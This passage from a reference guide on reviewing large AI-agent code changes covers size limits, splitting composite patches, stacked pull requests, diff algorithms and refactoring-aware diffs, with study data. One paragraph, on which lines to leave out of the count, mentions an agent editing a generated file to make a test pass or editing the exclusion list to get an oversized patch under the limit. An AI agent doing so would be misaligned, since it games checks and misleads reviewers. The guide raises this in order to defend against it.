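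The researchers then estimated how the size of a diff affected the odds that an agent would catch a bug, holding the model and other features of the change constant. An increase in size of one standard deviation, measured on a logarithmic scale, multiplied the odds by 0.59, which would lower a detection rate of 70 percent to 58 percent. The odds were also lower, by a factor of 0.80, for more mixed diffs, such as those combining source code with tests or configuration.

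Agents also had 2.6 times higher odds of success with bugs visible in the diff than with bugs that required checking other files, knowing the project or running the program. In two large company repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the diff, performance fell by up to 25.5 percent.

The benchmark may overstate the effect of size. It gives credit only for one known bug per task, and a larger diff probably contains other real bugs that an agent could find. Better models may also reduce the effect. For now, though, having an AI reviewer doesn't justify submitting a larger change. The AI is more useful as a second reader. People and the best agent together would have caught 82.1 percent of the bugs. The human contribution to that figure depends on the benchmark's design, since about half of its bugs were by definition ones that human reviewers had caught.

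### Choosing a limit

A team can work out a starting limit from the time a reviewer can give to one session:

largest change = reading speed × length of session

The two usual limits, 200 and 400 lines, both allow about an hour of review, at 200 and 400 lines an hour respectively.

A limit of 200 lines is a reasonable starting point for ordinary new code, with an explanation required for any change over 400. In Baum and colleagues' study, reviewers missed most of the defects in a 233-line change, so a change near the limit can still be reviewed poorly. A study of 330,343 pull requests found that very small changes are not the safest, so making every change as small as possible is not the solution either. A team that plants defects to test its reviewers can put similar ones in small and large changes, and lower the limit if reviewers miss many more in the large ones.

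Suppose an agent returns a patch of 3,000 lines. Reading it at 200 lines an hour takes 15 hours, which is a full working week at three one-hour sessions a day. Even at 400 lines an hour, it takes seven and a half hours. A reviewer who has only one hour can skim the whole patch, or read 200 lines properly and leave the other 2,800. If the defects are spread evenly and the reviewer finds half of those in the 200 lines, they catch about 3 percent of the defects in the patch (1/15 × 1/2).

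The reviewer then has three realistic choices:

- **Split the patch.** The total reading time may stay at 15 hours, but several people can share it, and each part can get a fresh reader. This works only if the parts make sense separately.
- **Read a chosen part.** The reviewer should choose the part by risk and state in the approval which files nobody read. Otherwise, colleagues will assume that the approval covers everything.
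- **Reject the patch.** This is easier to justify when an agent can try again cheaply. It is best done before anyone starts reading, with a narrower task for the next attempt, because the agent may rewrite the parts that the reviewer has already checked.

Meta's RADAR system makes a similar choice between whole changes, letting automated checks and an AI reviewer approve those that appear to be low-risk and sending riskier ones to people. It has merged more than 331,000 changes, which caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system selects changes that are unlikely to cause trouble, so the lower rate does not show that its reviews are as good as a person's. A change cannot be approved automatically if the estimated effort to review it is high, so a large, complicated patch still needs human review.

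### Which lines to leave out of the count

The limit should count only lines that somebody needs to read. As with time per changed line, this excludes generated code and lock files, which list the exact versions of outside packages. One new package can add thousands of lines to a lock file, and counting them would make the limit meaningless. A team can usually leave out unmodified copies of outside libraries too. Tests should count, because a wrong test can make wrong code look correct.

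Mechanical edits, such as replacing an old function name in 500 files, are a harder case for a size limit. According to Adams and colleagues, Meta can review a fixed script once and approve its output without an AI review of each change. If a language model makes the edits, the result can vary from file to file, so every change has to go through the checks. An agent's claim that it made the same edit everywhere is therefore not enough to exclude those lines from the count.

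Lines outside the count may get no check at all. An agent might edit a generated file directly to make a test pass, and the fix will disappear the next time someone generates the file. A changed lock file can bring in a vulnerable or malicious package. The automated build should therefore regenerate such files and compare the results with the submitted versions, and a scanner should check new packages. Copies of outside libraries need to be compared with the originals. A person should also approve any change to the list of excluded files, since an agent that can edit the list can get an oversized patch under the limit by excluding some of its files.

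## Splitting a large change into small reviewable ones

An oversized patch is easiest to split when it serves several unrelated purposes, because each purpose can become a separate change. Researchers call such a patch a composite or tangled change. Suppose an agent sets out to fix a bug, but also renames a function and upgrades a library, and returns everything as one diff. The reviewer has to work out which lines serve which purpose before judging any of them. If the upgrade later causes trouble, the team can't undo it without losing the fix, unless someone separates them by hand.

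People write composite changes too. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) and *ATOMIZER* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) both cite earlier studies in which 11 to 40 percent of commits were composite. In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) inspected 453 changes and found that 17 percent addressed more than one issue, with a range of 8 to 29 percent across projects. Hou and colleagues found 32 and 36 percent in samples from two other projects. The share may well be higher among agent changes, since agents often return a single patch at the end of a session (Lin, Zhou and Li, 2026, *AtomicCommitBench*).

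### Whether splitting helps reviewers

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this directly. They asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The changes combined a new feature with a refactoring (a change of structure meant to leave behavior the same) and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received two.

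| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 14 | 14 |
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Mean review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Reviewers who received separate pull requests raised fewer false alarms. This was the only statistically significant difference, and it is based on seven comments. Splitting had no clear effect on defects found, time spent or understanding of the change. Screen recordings showed that reviewers with separate pull requests opened more of the related files, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms.

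The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect on detection. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95 percent interval from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more defects found per reviewer, out of three. The change was also within the usual size limits, so the result is weak evidence about a patch of 3,000 lines.

Tao and Kim used a different measure and got a more encouraging result. Eighteen students answered questions about composite changes, such as what a change did and whether it contained a problem. Their mean score was 9.4 when the changes were split and 7.9 when they were not, and their times did not differ significantly. However, the changes averaged only 38 lines, and the researchers chose them from those their tool had split well.

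In one of those changes, a developer of the build tool Ant renamed a method's parameter, but the line that stored its value still used the old name. The tests passed, and the developer corrected the mistake later. Tao and Kim's tool put these few lines in a separate group, where a reviewer would have had a better chance of noticing the mistake.

### Grouping edits by what they define and use

Barnett, Bird and colleagues built an early splitting tool, ClusterChanges, at Microsoft, and described it in *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015). It takes the hunks from an ordinary diff and links two of them if any of these conditions holds:

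- Both are in the same method.
- One changes the definition of a type, field or method, and the other changes a place that uses it.
- Both change a use of the same element, whose definition is in the submitted files but has not changed.

If hunk A is linked to B, and B to C, all three form one group. About 42 percent of 1,000 changes to Microsoft Office had more than one group, not counting trivial groups such as edits within a single method. Of 20 developers who saw the tool's split of their own change, 16 agreed with it.

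These conditions miss edits that share a purpose but don't use each other's code. In one of Tao and Kim's examples, a developer made five methods return a copy of an array to protect the original. The five edits were nearly identical, but none depended on another. Tao and Kim therefore also linked edits with similar text and put all formatting-only edits in one group. Their tool split 54 of 78 composite changes (69 percent) exactly as three human judges had agreed.

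Later methods look for indirect links with a program dependency graph. Each statement is a point in the graph, and a line joins two statements if one uses a value that the other sets, or if one decides whether the other runs. The methods combine the graphs of the old and new versions, then cluster the changed statements. A common technique starts with each statement in its own group and keeps merging the two most similar groups until the remaining groups are too different to merge. Two such methods, UTango and HD-GNN, measure similarity with a neural network.

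Dependencies between edits don't always show which edits share a purpose. Zhu and colleagues give an example from a real project in which one edit corrected a variable's type and another a wrong function name. Both edits involved the same variable, so a graph method based on dependencies would group them even though the fixes were unrelated. Hou and colleagues show the opposite problem with edits that created, queried and deleted the same test index in three separate loops. These edits had a single purpose but no dependency between them.

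### Grouping edits by purpose

Language models can use names, comments and general knowledge of programming to guess why someone made an edit. Zhu and colleagues' Atomizer gathers changed statements that depend on each other into pieces, along with the unchanged lines needed to understand them. For each piece, the model describes what changed, how that affects the program and why the developer probably did it. It then groups pieces of the same category, such as bug fixes, if their purposes also match. Another agent looks for pieces that don't fit their group and sends them back to be regrouped, for up to three rounds.

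Hou and colleagues' ColaUntangle uses three agents to split a change. One proposes groups based on dependencies, while another looks for shared purpose, similar edits and cosmetic changes. The third combines their proposals and revises the result until the other two agree or three rounds have passed.

Hou and colleagues compared several methods on about 1,600 C# and 14,000 Java composite commits:

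| Method | Correct on C# | Correct on Java |
|---|---|---|
| ClusterChanges | 7% | 17% |
| UTango | 46% | 34% |
| HD-GNN | 50% | 38% |
| One language model with a plain prompt | 60% | 59% |
| ColaUntangle | 72% | 69% |

Atomizer scored 57 percent on C# in its own evaluation, which used only the newest tenth of the commits. That is better than HD-GNN but no better than the plain prompt in the table, so much of the gain over older methods may come from the language model itself.

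These figures use the following measure:

accuracy = changed statements in the correct group / all changed statements

Some papers also report accuracy over all statements, including unchanged ones, and those scores are often above 90 percent. Zhu and colleagues illustrate why with a file of 100 statements, of which five were changed. A method that groups three of the five correctly scores 60 percent on changed statements and 98 percent overall.

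Researchers made the test cases by merging separate commits, and they count a statement as correctly grouped if it is assigned to its original commit. That grouping isn't always the best one. Hou and colleagues examined 50 of ColaUntangle's errors and found that 17 came from original commits that already mixed separate changes. In another case, the tool separated a bug fix from its tests, as the original commits had, and a developer objected that the two belonged together. A reviewer would usually agree with the developer, because the tests help to judge the fix.

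Artificial mixtures may also be too easy to split. Lin and colleagues took 800 real runs of consecutive commits by one developer, merged each run into a single patch and asked agents to split it again. They scored whether the agent and the developer agreed on keeping each pair of hunks together, with 1 meaning identical groups and 0 meaning no better than chance. The agents scored between 0.29 (Kimi K2.5) and 0.46 (GPT-5.4). A simpler method scored 0.33 higher on artificial mixtures than on comparable real patches. Zhu and colleagues found no such drop on a small set of real commits labeled by experts, where Atomizer scored 62 percent on C# and 65 percent on Java. Newer models probably do better than the ones tested, but a person should still treat an automatic split as a draft.

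Splitting a large change by file works poorly. In 35 percent of Lin and colleagues' patches, at least one file contained hunks from different commits, and 60 percent of the original commits touched more than one file.

### Why every part has to run

A good split leaves a working program after each part, because the team may merge one part weeks before the next, or a reviewer may want to run the program at that point. Developers also search for the origin of a bug with git bisect, which repeatedly tests a version halfway between a good one and a bad one. The search gets stuck on versions that can't start. The Linux kernel's guidelines therefore require the kernel to build and run after every patch in a series.

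*Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two edits that have to go into the same commit. One replaces `local` with `sqlite` in a list of storage options, and the other changes the default option from `local` to `sqlite`. With only one of them applied, the program looks for an option that isn't in the list and crashes as it loads.

Their method, RucTangle, checks for this:

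1. An agent groups the edits by purpose and proposes an order.
2. The program applies the commits one at a time and checks the code after each.
3. If a check fails, it tries a different order, guided by the error message.
4. If that doesn't help, the agent revises the groups, up to twice.
5. As a last resort, the program merges the failing commit with the following ones until the code runs.

On 131 patches written by an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, every version in RucTangle's histories passed the check. Other methods produced histories with at least one failing version 21 to 37 percent of the time. RucTangle still split the patches finely, into a median of eight commits.

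The check only requires that the testing program can find and load the tests, not that they pass. On average, 1.7 percent of the tests that passed on the finished patch broke at some point in RucTangle's histories, compared with 16 to 32 percent for the other methods. A team should run the full tests after each commit, since code can give wrong results even when its tests load.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether these histories help agents repair 453 patches that had broken existing tests. The split history raised the success rate from 27 to 31 percent for one model and from 31 to 36 percent for another. Of four other models, two improved, one stayed the same and one did slightly worse. The agents also received the result of a bisect search, so splitting alone may not explain the gains. The study did not test whether the histories help human reviewers.

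### Splitting a change to twelve files

Suppose a billing program gives customers abroad the wrong due date, and an agent returns an (invented) patch to 12 files. The patch fixes the bug, renames the function `calc` to `due_date`, and upgrades a date library from version 2 to version 3. A person or an agent can split it as follows:

1. **Save the finished patch on a branch and run the tests.** Splitting won't repair a patch that already fails.
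2. **List the purposes.** Here they are the rename, the upgrade and the fix.
3. **Assign every hunk to a purpose.** The rename affects eight files. The upgrade affects the list of required packages, the lock file and `calendar.py`, which called a function that version 3 no longer has. The fix affects `invoices.py`, which the rename also touches, and adds a new test file.
4. **Find out what each part needs.** The fix calls `to_local`, which exists only in version 3 of the library, and it uses the new name `due_date`. It therefore has to come after both other parts.
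5. **Build the commits in order and run the tests after each.**
6. **Compare the last commit with the saved branch.** A diff between them should be empty. Otherwise, the split has changed the code.

| Order | Commit | Files | Needs | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rename `calc` | 8 | Nothing | Behavior stays the same |
| 2 | Upgrade the library | 3 | Nothing | Release notes, new packages, the change to `calendar.py` |
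| 3 | Fix the due date | 2 | 1 and 2 | The logic, and whether the new test fails without the fix |

The files add up to 13 because `invoices.py` appears twice. In that file, the rename and the fix even share a line, so whoever splits the patch has to write an intermediate version:

```python
# Before the patch
due = calc(order.placed)

# After commit 1
due = due_date(order.placed)

# After commit 3
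due = due_date(to_local(order.placed, customer.zone))
```

The middle line appears in neither the original file nor the agent's patch, so a tool that only sorts whole hunks could not produce it. Such cases seem uncommon, since 97.7 percent of hunks in Lin and colleagues' data came entirely from one commit.

The first two commits could be swapped so that the team can merge the rename while someone examines the new library version. The change to `calendar.py` has to stay with the upgrade, because the program would otherwise call a missing function. The new test has to stay with the fix, or the tests would fail until the fix is merged. If the fix is urgent and could work with the old library, it may be better to have the agent rewrite it for version 2, then merge it first.

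### Asking for small changes from the start

Avoiding the composite patch is often simpler. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) finds that agents tend to address several issues at once, and recommends giving them one small, self-contained task or planning a series of smaller pull requests. In the billing example, the developer could first ask only for the upgrade, review it, and then ask for the fix. If they reject the upgrade, the agent won't have built anything on it yet.

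Lin and colleagues point out a drawback of committing during the work. An agent may misunderstand the request and change course only after being corrected, so a reviewer who reads its commits in order may study code that a later commit removes. If the change is split after the work is finished, the reviewer sees only the code that remains. Lin and colleagues tested only splitting afterwards, so their results can't show which approach works better.

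A reasonable rule is to ask for separate changes when the parts are known in advance, and to split the change afterwards when the agent had to explore. Even then, the developer can tell the agent to report unrelated problems without fixing them, which prevents many composite changes. Splitting afterwards takes little computing time. RucTangle took under five minutes per patch on average, not counting the time a person needs to check the result.

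### Reviewing a stack of changes

When one part depends on another, the author can submit them as stacked changes, a series in which each change builds on the one before it. Without a stack, the author either waits for the first part to merge before submitting the second, or submits a second diff that repeats the first. A stack lets reviewers work on all parts at once, and each diff shows only its own change.

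GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026) announced built-in support for stacks in July. Each pull request in a stack targets the branch of the one below it, but according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*, every layer must meet the rules of the branch where the whole stack will land, usually the main one. Required checks therefore apply even to a middle layer that targets a less protected branch. Teams can merge one or more layers from the bottom, and GitHub then updates the remaining pull requests to build on the result. In July, GitHub was still rolling out support for merge queues, which line up approved changes and test them before merging. Separate tools such as Graphite and ghstack also manage stacks.

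When a lower layer of a stack is corrected, the layers above it have to be updated too. Suppose the three billing commits form a stack, and a reviewer of the bottom one prefers the name `payment_date` to `due_date`. The author changes the bottom layer, then rebases the two layers above, which means replaying them on top of the new version. The upgrade replays without trouble, but the fix changes the same line of `invoices.py`, so Git reports a conflict that someone has to resolve. Anyone who had approved the fix should look at it again, because its code has changed. If a reviewer of the top layer finds a mistake that began lower down, the correction belongs in the lower layer, because otherwise the team could merge that layer with the mistake still in it.

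This takes much more work in tall stacks. If each layer of a five-layer stack needs one correction, at separate times, the layers above have to be replayed 10 times (4 + 3 + 2 + 1), and with ten layers the total is 45. An agent can do much of this work, but every conflict it resolves produces new code that someone has to check. InfoQ (2026) listed conflicts among the problems that GitHub's private preview had yet to solve when it began in April.

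Each layer in a stack also has to wait for those below it, so a bottom layer that sits unreviewed for a week blocks everything above it. If the reviewer rejects that layer, the rest may need rewriting. Independent changes should therefore go into separate pull requests. In the billing example, the rename and the upgrade are independent, so stacking them adds an unnecessary delay. GitHub's stacks also have to stay within one repository, so outside contributors who work in their own copy of a project can't use them.

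Reviewers can miss delocalized defects, which are visible only when comparing two places in the code, if those places are in different layers. One person should therefore read the combined diff before the last layer merges, paying most attention to where one layer uses code from another.

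## Choosing a diff that separates moved code from changed behavior

Even when a rename or move has its own commit, someone still has to check that nothing else changed. An ordinary diff makes this slow because it marks moved lines the same way as rewritten ones. Reviewers can make the diff more useful by changing how the program matches the two versions. Some programs can also detect a move or rename and show only the edits inside it.

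### How a line-based diff finds the changes

A line-based diff program looks for the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of lines that both versions contain in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. It leaves those lines unmarked, marks every other old line as removed and marks every other new line as added. If the old version has N lines, the new one has M, and they have L lines in common, then

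number of edits = (N − L) + (M − L) = N + M − 2L

The resulting list of removals and additions is called an edit script. The longer the common subsequence, the shorter the script.

Eugene Myers, whose 1986 algorithm is still Git's default, used a small example in which each letter stands for a line. The old version is ABCABBA and the new one is CBABAC. The longest common subsequence has four letters, such as CABA, so the shortest script has 7 + 6 − 8 = 5 edits:

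```diff
-A
-B
 C
+B
 A
 B
-B
 A
+C
```

Myers's algorithm works on a grid with the old version along the top and the new version down the side. A step to the right removes an old line, a step down adds a new line, and a diagonal step keeps a line that both versions share. Only steps right and down count as edits. The algorithm finds the furthest points reachable with one edit, then with two, and so on, taking diagonal steps wherever possible. It stores only the furthest point on each diagonal, so it is fast when the versions are similar. The first path to reach the bottom right corner uses the fewest possible edits.

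In the example, the path below gets there first. The point (3, 1) means the algorithm has processed three old lines and one new line.

| Edits so far | Latest edit | Free matches after it | Point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove A | None | (1, 0) |
| 2 | Remove B | C | (3, 1) |
| 3 | Add B | A, B | (5, 4) |
| 4 | Remove B | A | (7, 5) |
| 5 | Add C | None | (7, 6) |

Other scripts also need only five edits, including one that keeps BABA and marks both Cs in the new version as additions. Nothing in the text shows which script matches what the author did.

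The same ambiguity arises in code, where blank lines and closing braces occur many times. A diff program may match the closing brace of one function with that of another and produce a hunk that starts in the middle of one function and ends in the middle of the next. The patience algorithm avoids many of these mismatches by starting with lines that occur exactly once in each version. It matches the longest series of these lines that appears in the same order in both versions, then repeats the process in the gaps between them. The histogram algorithm extends this idea to lines that occur more than once, preferring the rarest. Both may produce a longer edit script than Myers's algorithm, but it is usually easier to read.

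The choice of diff algorithm seldom makes a large difference. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BDiff*, built their own diff tool on top of Git's and ran it with each of Git's four algorithms on 2,976 changed files. The length of the edit script differed in only 144 cases, and histogram gave the shortest script most often, in 75 of them. Histogram is a sensible default, and `git diff --histogram` turns it on. But *Toward Interactive Optimization of Source Code Differences* (2024) gives an example where a more readable diff exists that neither Myers nor histogram can produce, and argues for letting a patch's author correct its diff before others read it.

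### Indented and moved blocks

Suppose an agent wraps 30 lines of code in a new condition and indents each by four more spaces. The diff shows 30 removals and 31 additions, although only one line is new, because it treats every reindented line as changed. `git diff -w` and the equivalent setting on GitHub ignore whitespace, so they show only the new condition and, in languages that need one, a closing brace.

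Diffs of real changes can be just as misleading. *Understanding Code Change with Micro-Changes* (Chen, Lanza and Hayashi, 2024) shows a diff from HikariCP, a database library, with nearly 40 changed lines, although the developer had only inverted one condition and moved a piece of code.

Ignoring whitespace is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a loop or a condition:

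```python
# Before: charges shipping for every item
for item in order.items:
    total += item.price
    total += shipping

# After: charges shipping once
for item in order.items:
    total += item.price
total += shipping
```

These versions differ only in whitespace, so a diff that ignores whitespace shows no changes. A reviewer can use such a diff to find the new logic, but should then check the ordinary diff for lines that have moved into or out of a block.

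Moved code is a harder problem, because a common subsequence has to keep its lines in order. When two blocks swap places, the program can match only one of them and has to show the other as removed and added. It may not even pick the block that the author moved. In this (invented) example, an agent was asked to turn the check for large orders into a separate function:

```diff
 def close_order(order):
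     order.closed = True
-    if order.total > 500:
+    flag_large(order)
+    save(order)
+
+def flag_large(order):
+    if order.total >= 500:
         order.needs_check = True
         notify_manager(order)
-    save(order)
```

The diff shows the call to `save` as removed and added, although the agent never touched it. It shows the two lines that did move as unchanged context, because matching two lines gives a shorter edit script than matching one. The patience and histogram algorithms match the same lines here. The change from `>` to `>=`, which nobody requested, is easy to miss among the other marks.

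Git's `--color-moved` option colors moved blocks differently from other changes, and adding `--color-moved-ws=allow-indentation-change` lets it recognize blocks whose indentation has changed. An edited line inside a moved block keeps the usual color, so it stands out. This is probably the easiest improvement for command-line reviewers, but it can only color lines that the diff has already marked as removed or added. It would not help with the two lines that moved to `flag_large`.

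### Comparing parsed code

A syntax-aware diff starts by parsing each version into a syntax tree. In the tree for the code above, the function contains a condition, which in turn contains a comparison and two statements. The tool then matches parts of the old tree with parts of the new one and works out the edits from the result:

- A part with no match in the new tree is a deletion.
- A part with no match in the old tree is an insertion.
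- A matched part with a new value, such as a different name or operator, is an update.
- A matched part in a different place is a move.

GumTree, the best-known research tool of this kind, matches the trees in two phases. It first searches from the top down for the largest identical pieces. It then works upward from those pieces to match the larger structures around them, such as two functions that share most of their contents. For the late-fee change at the start of this reference, a syntax-aware diff could show the move of the number 30 into a new assignment as one item and the change from `>` to `>=`, which alters the rule, as another.

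Programmers can also use Difftastic, a free command-line tool by Wilfred Hughes. It supports many languages, parses the old and new code into syntax trees, and looks for the closest match between them, so re-wrapped code produces few marks. It highlights new and removed parts but does not label moves, and programmers can read its output but cannot apply it as a patch. If a file has too many changes or the parser finds errors, Difftastic falls back to comparing text.

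GumTree works well on small bug fixes but much less well on refactorings, which is where reviewers need it most. Alikhanifard and Tsantalis (2024) tested this with a benchmark of correct matches for 800 bug fixes and 188 refactoring commits in Java. They compared their own differ, which is based on the refactoring detector RefactoringMiner, with five others, three of which were versions of GumTree:

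| | RefactoringMiner | Five other differs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches found in bug fixes | 99.6% | 98–99% |
| Bug fixes with a perfect diff | 89% | 68–76% |
| Correct matches found in refactorings | 99.5% | 71–76% |
| Refactorings with a perfect diff | 82% | 6–15% |

These figures are for whole statements. When the researchers also checked the parts of each statement, RefactoringMiner's share of perfect diffs for refactorings fell to 70 percent, and GumTree's better version scored 8.5 percent. RefactoringMiner's developers also created the benchmark, so its lead might be smaller in an independent test. The evaluation covered only Java and measured correct matches, not whether reviewers found more defects.

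Some of GumTree's errors could seriously mislead a reviewer. In a change to the build tool Buck, a developer moved almost the whole body of `getAllPaths` into a new function, `getAllPathsWork`, and had the old function call it. GumTree matched the old function with the new one, as if the developer had renamed it, because that gave a shorter edit script. GumTree also compares one pair of files at a time, so when a developer of the database Crate moved two functions into another file, it matched them with unrelated new functions in the original file, which again looked like renaming. When a developer of the storage system Alluxio replaced two copies of the same code with one function, GumTree could match only one copy with it and matched the other with unrelated new code.

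RefactoringMiner avoids these errors by using Java-specific information, such as which function a call refers to. This makes it harder to extend to other languages, whereas GumTree's general method needs only a parser for each language.

### Why many reviewers prefer text

Lu and colleagues argue against syntax-aware diffs because a reviewer usually needs to see what changed in the text before thinking about structure. Projects also mix several languages, and each needs a parser that is updated for new versions. In their tests, GumTree failed on 69 XML files and reported no difference in 128 cases because it can't detect formatting changes.

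Their tool, BDiff, compares text but can recognize moved or copied blocks. It takes the removed and added lines from Git, lists possible moves, copies and line edits, and chooses the combination that explains the change with the fewest and most plausible edits. In one of their examples, from the Python formatter Black, Git shows 4 removed and 13 added lines where a developer had moved a three-line block into one branch of a condition and copied it into another.

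Five software engineers and five graduate students scored the results of six tools from 1 to 6, on 60 changes each. BDiff averaged 5.73, Git 4.61 and GumTree 4.09. Three of the five engineers said GumTree's output was hard to understand, and one rater complained that its side-by-side view did not line up matching lines.

BDiff's developers ran this evaluation, and they displayed GumTree in its own interface and the other tools in a common one. A tool also received the lowest score whenever it failed to analyze a change. The scores therefore support the claim that programmers find unfamiliar output difficult more strongly than they support the claim that text is the better basis for a diff. In a separate test with artificial edits, BDiff correctly identified about 83 percent of moves and copies, and raters found some complex changes harder to follow in BDiff than in Git.

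The researchers also asked two language models to produce diffs. GPT-5-mini averaged 4.13 and the open model Qwen3-32B averaged 1.53, and both made mistakes on simple changes. GPT-5-mini took 38 seconds on average, compared with 0.05 seconds for Git. Newer models would probably do better, but a program can compute a diff exactly, so there is little reason to use a model.

Evidence from both sides of this debate suggests the shortest diff may not be the clearest. GumTree's edit scripts were shorter than BDiff's on average, but raters preferred BDiff. In the Buck example, the correct description of the change was longer than the misleading one.

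There is even less evidence about layout. No published experiment seems to have compared how many defects reviewers find in unified and side-by-side diffs. *First Come First Served* showed all its participants side-by-side diffs, as did Baum and colleagues' experiment on the size of changes. Reviewers can therefore use whichever layout they find more convenient.

### Showing only the edits inside moved code

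Refactoring-aware review goes further than marking a move. The tool identifies the refactoring, lines up the old and new code, and shows what else changed. For the `close_order` example, a detector such as RefactoringMiner works roughly as follows:

1. It matches functions that have the same name and parameters in both versions. Here that is `close_order`.
2. It compares their statements and finds that the condition has gone from `close_order`, along with the two lines inside it. A call to a new function, `flag_large`, is in their place.
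3. It compares the missing statements with the body of `flag_large`. To allow for small edits, it tries replacing names and other parts of a statement, and accepts a match only if this makes the two statements identical.
4. It reports that `flag_large` was extracted from `close_order`.

To find a function that someone moved to another file, the detector compares the functions left unmatched in all the changed files. A refactoring-aware diff can then show the extracted function next to the code it came from:

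```diff
 Extracted from close_order to flag_large:
-    if order.total > 500:
+    if order.total >= 500:
         order.needs_check = True
         notify_manager(order)
```

The unrequested edit is now the only marked difference. The reviewer also has to check the new call in `close_order`, but no longer has to work out whether `save` changed.

In the best field test so far, *RAID* (Brito and Valente, 2021) added this kind of view to GitHub's diffs. Eight professional developers used it for three months on four projects. Clicking a button next to a refactoring opened a window with the old and new code lined up. The median number of changed lines to review fell from 14.5 to 2 for a moved function and from 113 to 55 for an extracted one. Most moves were between files, and most of those within a file shifted the code at least 40 lines, so reviewers using an ordinary diff would have had to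 scroll to find the other half.

Developers seemed to use the view where it saved the most work. They clicked 29 percent of the buttons for moved functions but 13 percent of those for functions with changed parameters or return types, changes that an ordinary diff already shows clearly. All eight developers said the tool improved on GitHub's diff. But the study estimated effort from line counts and distances, and did not measure whether reviewers worked faster or found more defects.

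Brito and Valente checked by hand the moves and extractions that the detector reported, and found that 10 of the 76 were false. In earlier tests on the same programming language, the detector had missed about 20 percent of refactorings. False detections could do more harm than missed ones, which only leave the reviewer with the ordinary diff. A false detection could present new code as a small edit to old code, so the full diff should stay one click away.

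In a study by Ge and colleagues, cited by Brito and Valente, 33 of 35 developers said refactorings can slow down the review of other changes, and 32 thought automatic detection could help. Ge and colleagues' tool had reviewers read the other changes first and the refactored code afterwards. This order works less well when a refactored function also contains a new edit, which is common. In a study cited by Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 46 percent of refactored program elements were edited or refactored again in the same commit.

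Chen and colleagues extend the idea to edits that do change behavior. Their tool names 20 kinds of change to conditions, including a shifted boundary such as `>` becoming `>=`, and could account for 67 percent of the condition changes in 73 Java projects. Labels like these might draw attention to the small edits that matter most, though the study did not test this with reviewers.

### How much effort refactorings take to review

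At Xerox, changes described as refactorings took significantly longer to review than other changes and led to more discussion. *Refactoring Practices in the Context of Modern Code Review* (AlOmar, AlRubaye and colleagues, 2021) compared 161 review requests for refactorings with 161 others by the same developers in the same parts of the software. Of 24 Xerox developers surveyed, 17 worried that a refactoring might break something that used to work, and 11 named poor documentation as a difficulty.

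AlOmar, Mkaouer and Chouchen (2022), in *Code Review Practices for Refactoring Changes*, found a similar pattern in OpenStack, a large open-source project for running cloud services. They compared 5,505 reviews of refactorings with the same number of other reviews:

| Median per review | Refactorings | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 |
| Comments | 9 | 6 |
| Revisions | 3 | 2 |
| Files changed | 3 | 1 |
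| Lines added and removed | 114 | 11 |

The last row makes the others hard to interpret. The typical refactoring was ten times as long but received only one and a half times as many comments, so reviewers may have examined each line less closely. Some of the lines were probably moved code that needed little reading. The study didn't compare changes of similar size, so it can't show that refactorings are harder to review for any reason other than their length. It also counted a change as a refactoring only if its title and description both mentioned refactoring, so some changes in the other group may have contained refactorings too.

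### Why a refactoring label needs checking

It would be convenient if a tool could certify that a refactoring leaves behavior the same, but no tool can do this for every change. Suppose one existed, and someone used it to compare these two functions, where `run` executes any chosen program and discards its output:

```python
def old():
    return 0

def new():
    run(program)
    return 0
```

The two functions behave the same if the chosen program eventually stops, but if it runs forever, `new` never returns. The tool's answer would therefore show whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this.

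Tools can still prove that many changes are safe, such as renaming a variable used only within one function. But for some changes they have to report "unknown" or risk being wrong. They also need a definition of behavior, because two versions may return the same results while one takes ten times as long or writes different messages to a log.

A refactoring-aware diff checks only whether code stayed the same when it moved, and identical code can behave differently in a new place. Suppose an agent moves a function that calculates a charge using a constant called `RATE`, and the old and new files define `RATE` with different values. The diff shows no edits inside the function, but the program now charges a different amount. Renaming can also change behavior. If a program saves data under its field names, renaming a field can leave the program unable to read old files.

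Reviewers can also misjudge a refactoring because they can't see all the code that depends on it. In di Biase and colleagues' experiment, a reviewer objected that only one class used a method, when related classes used it too.

*Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6 percent of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. This is another reason to ask agents to put cleanup in a separate commit.

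An AI reviewer can help look for risky refactorings. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model judge whether each refactoring in a patch is necessary and safe, then recommend keeping, fixing or removing it. The model can answer "uncertain" if the diff doesn't contain enough information. The prompt is also a good checklist for people, but a model's verdict of "safe" doesn't prove that a refactoring is safe.

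Practitioners seem to be wary of the label already. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 of them how willing they would be to accept changes that had passed the automated checks without asking for more explanation. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

| Type of change | Human author | AI author | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 12.6 |
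| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 18.4 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 18.0 |
| Refactoring with no change in behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% | 32.6 |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 10.9 |
| Code that runs several tasks at once | 12.1% | 11.3% | 0.8 |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 4.2 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.9 |

Willingness to accept a change without explanation fell most for refactorings when the author was an AI. Of the respondents, 61 percent rated the AI-authored refactoring lower than the human-authored one, and 9 percent rated it higher. The drops for riskier changes are small partly because few people would accept those without explanation, whether a human or an AI wrote them.

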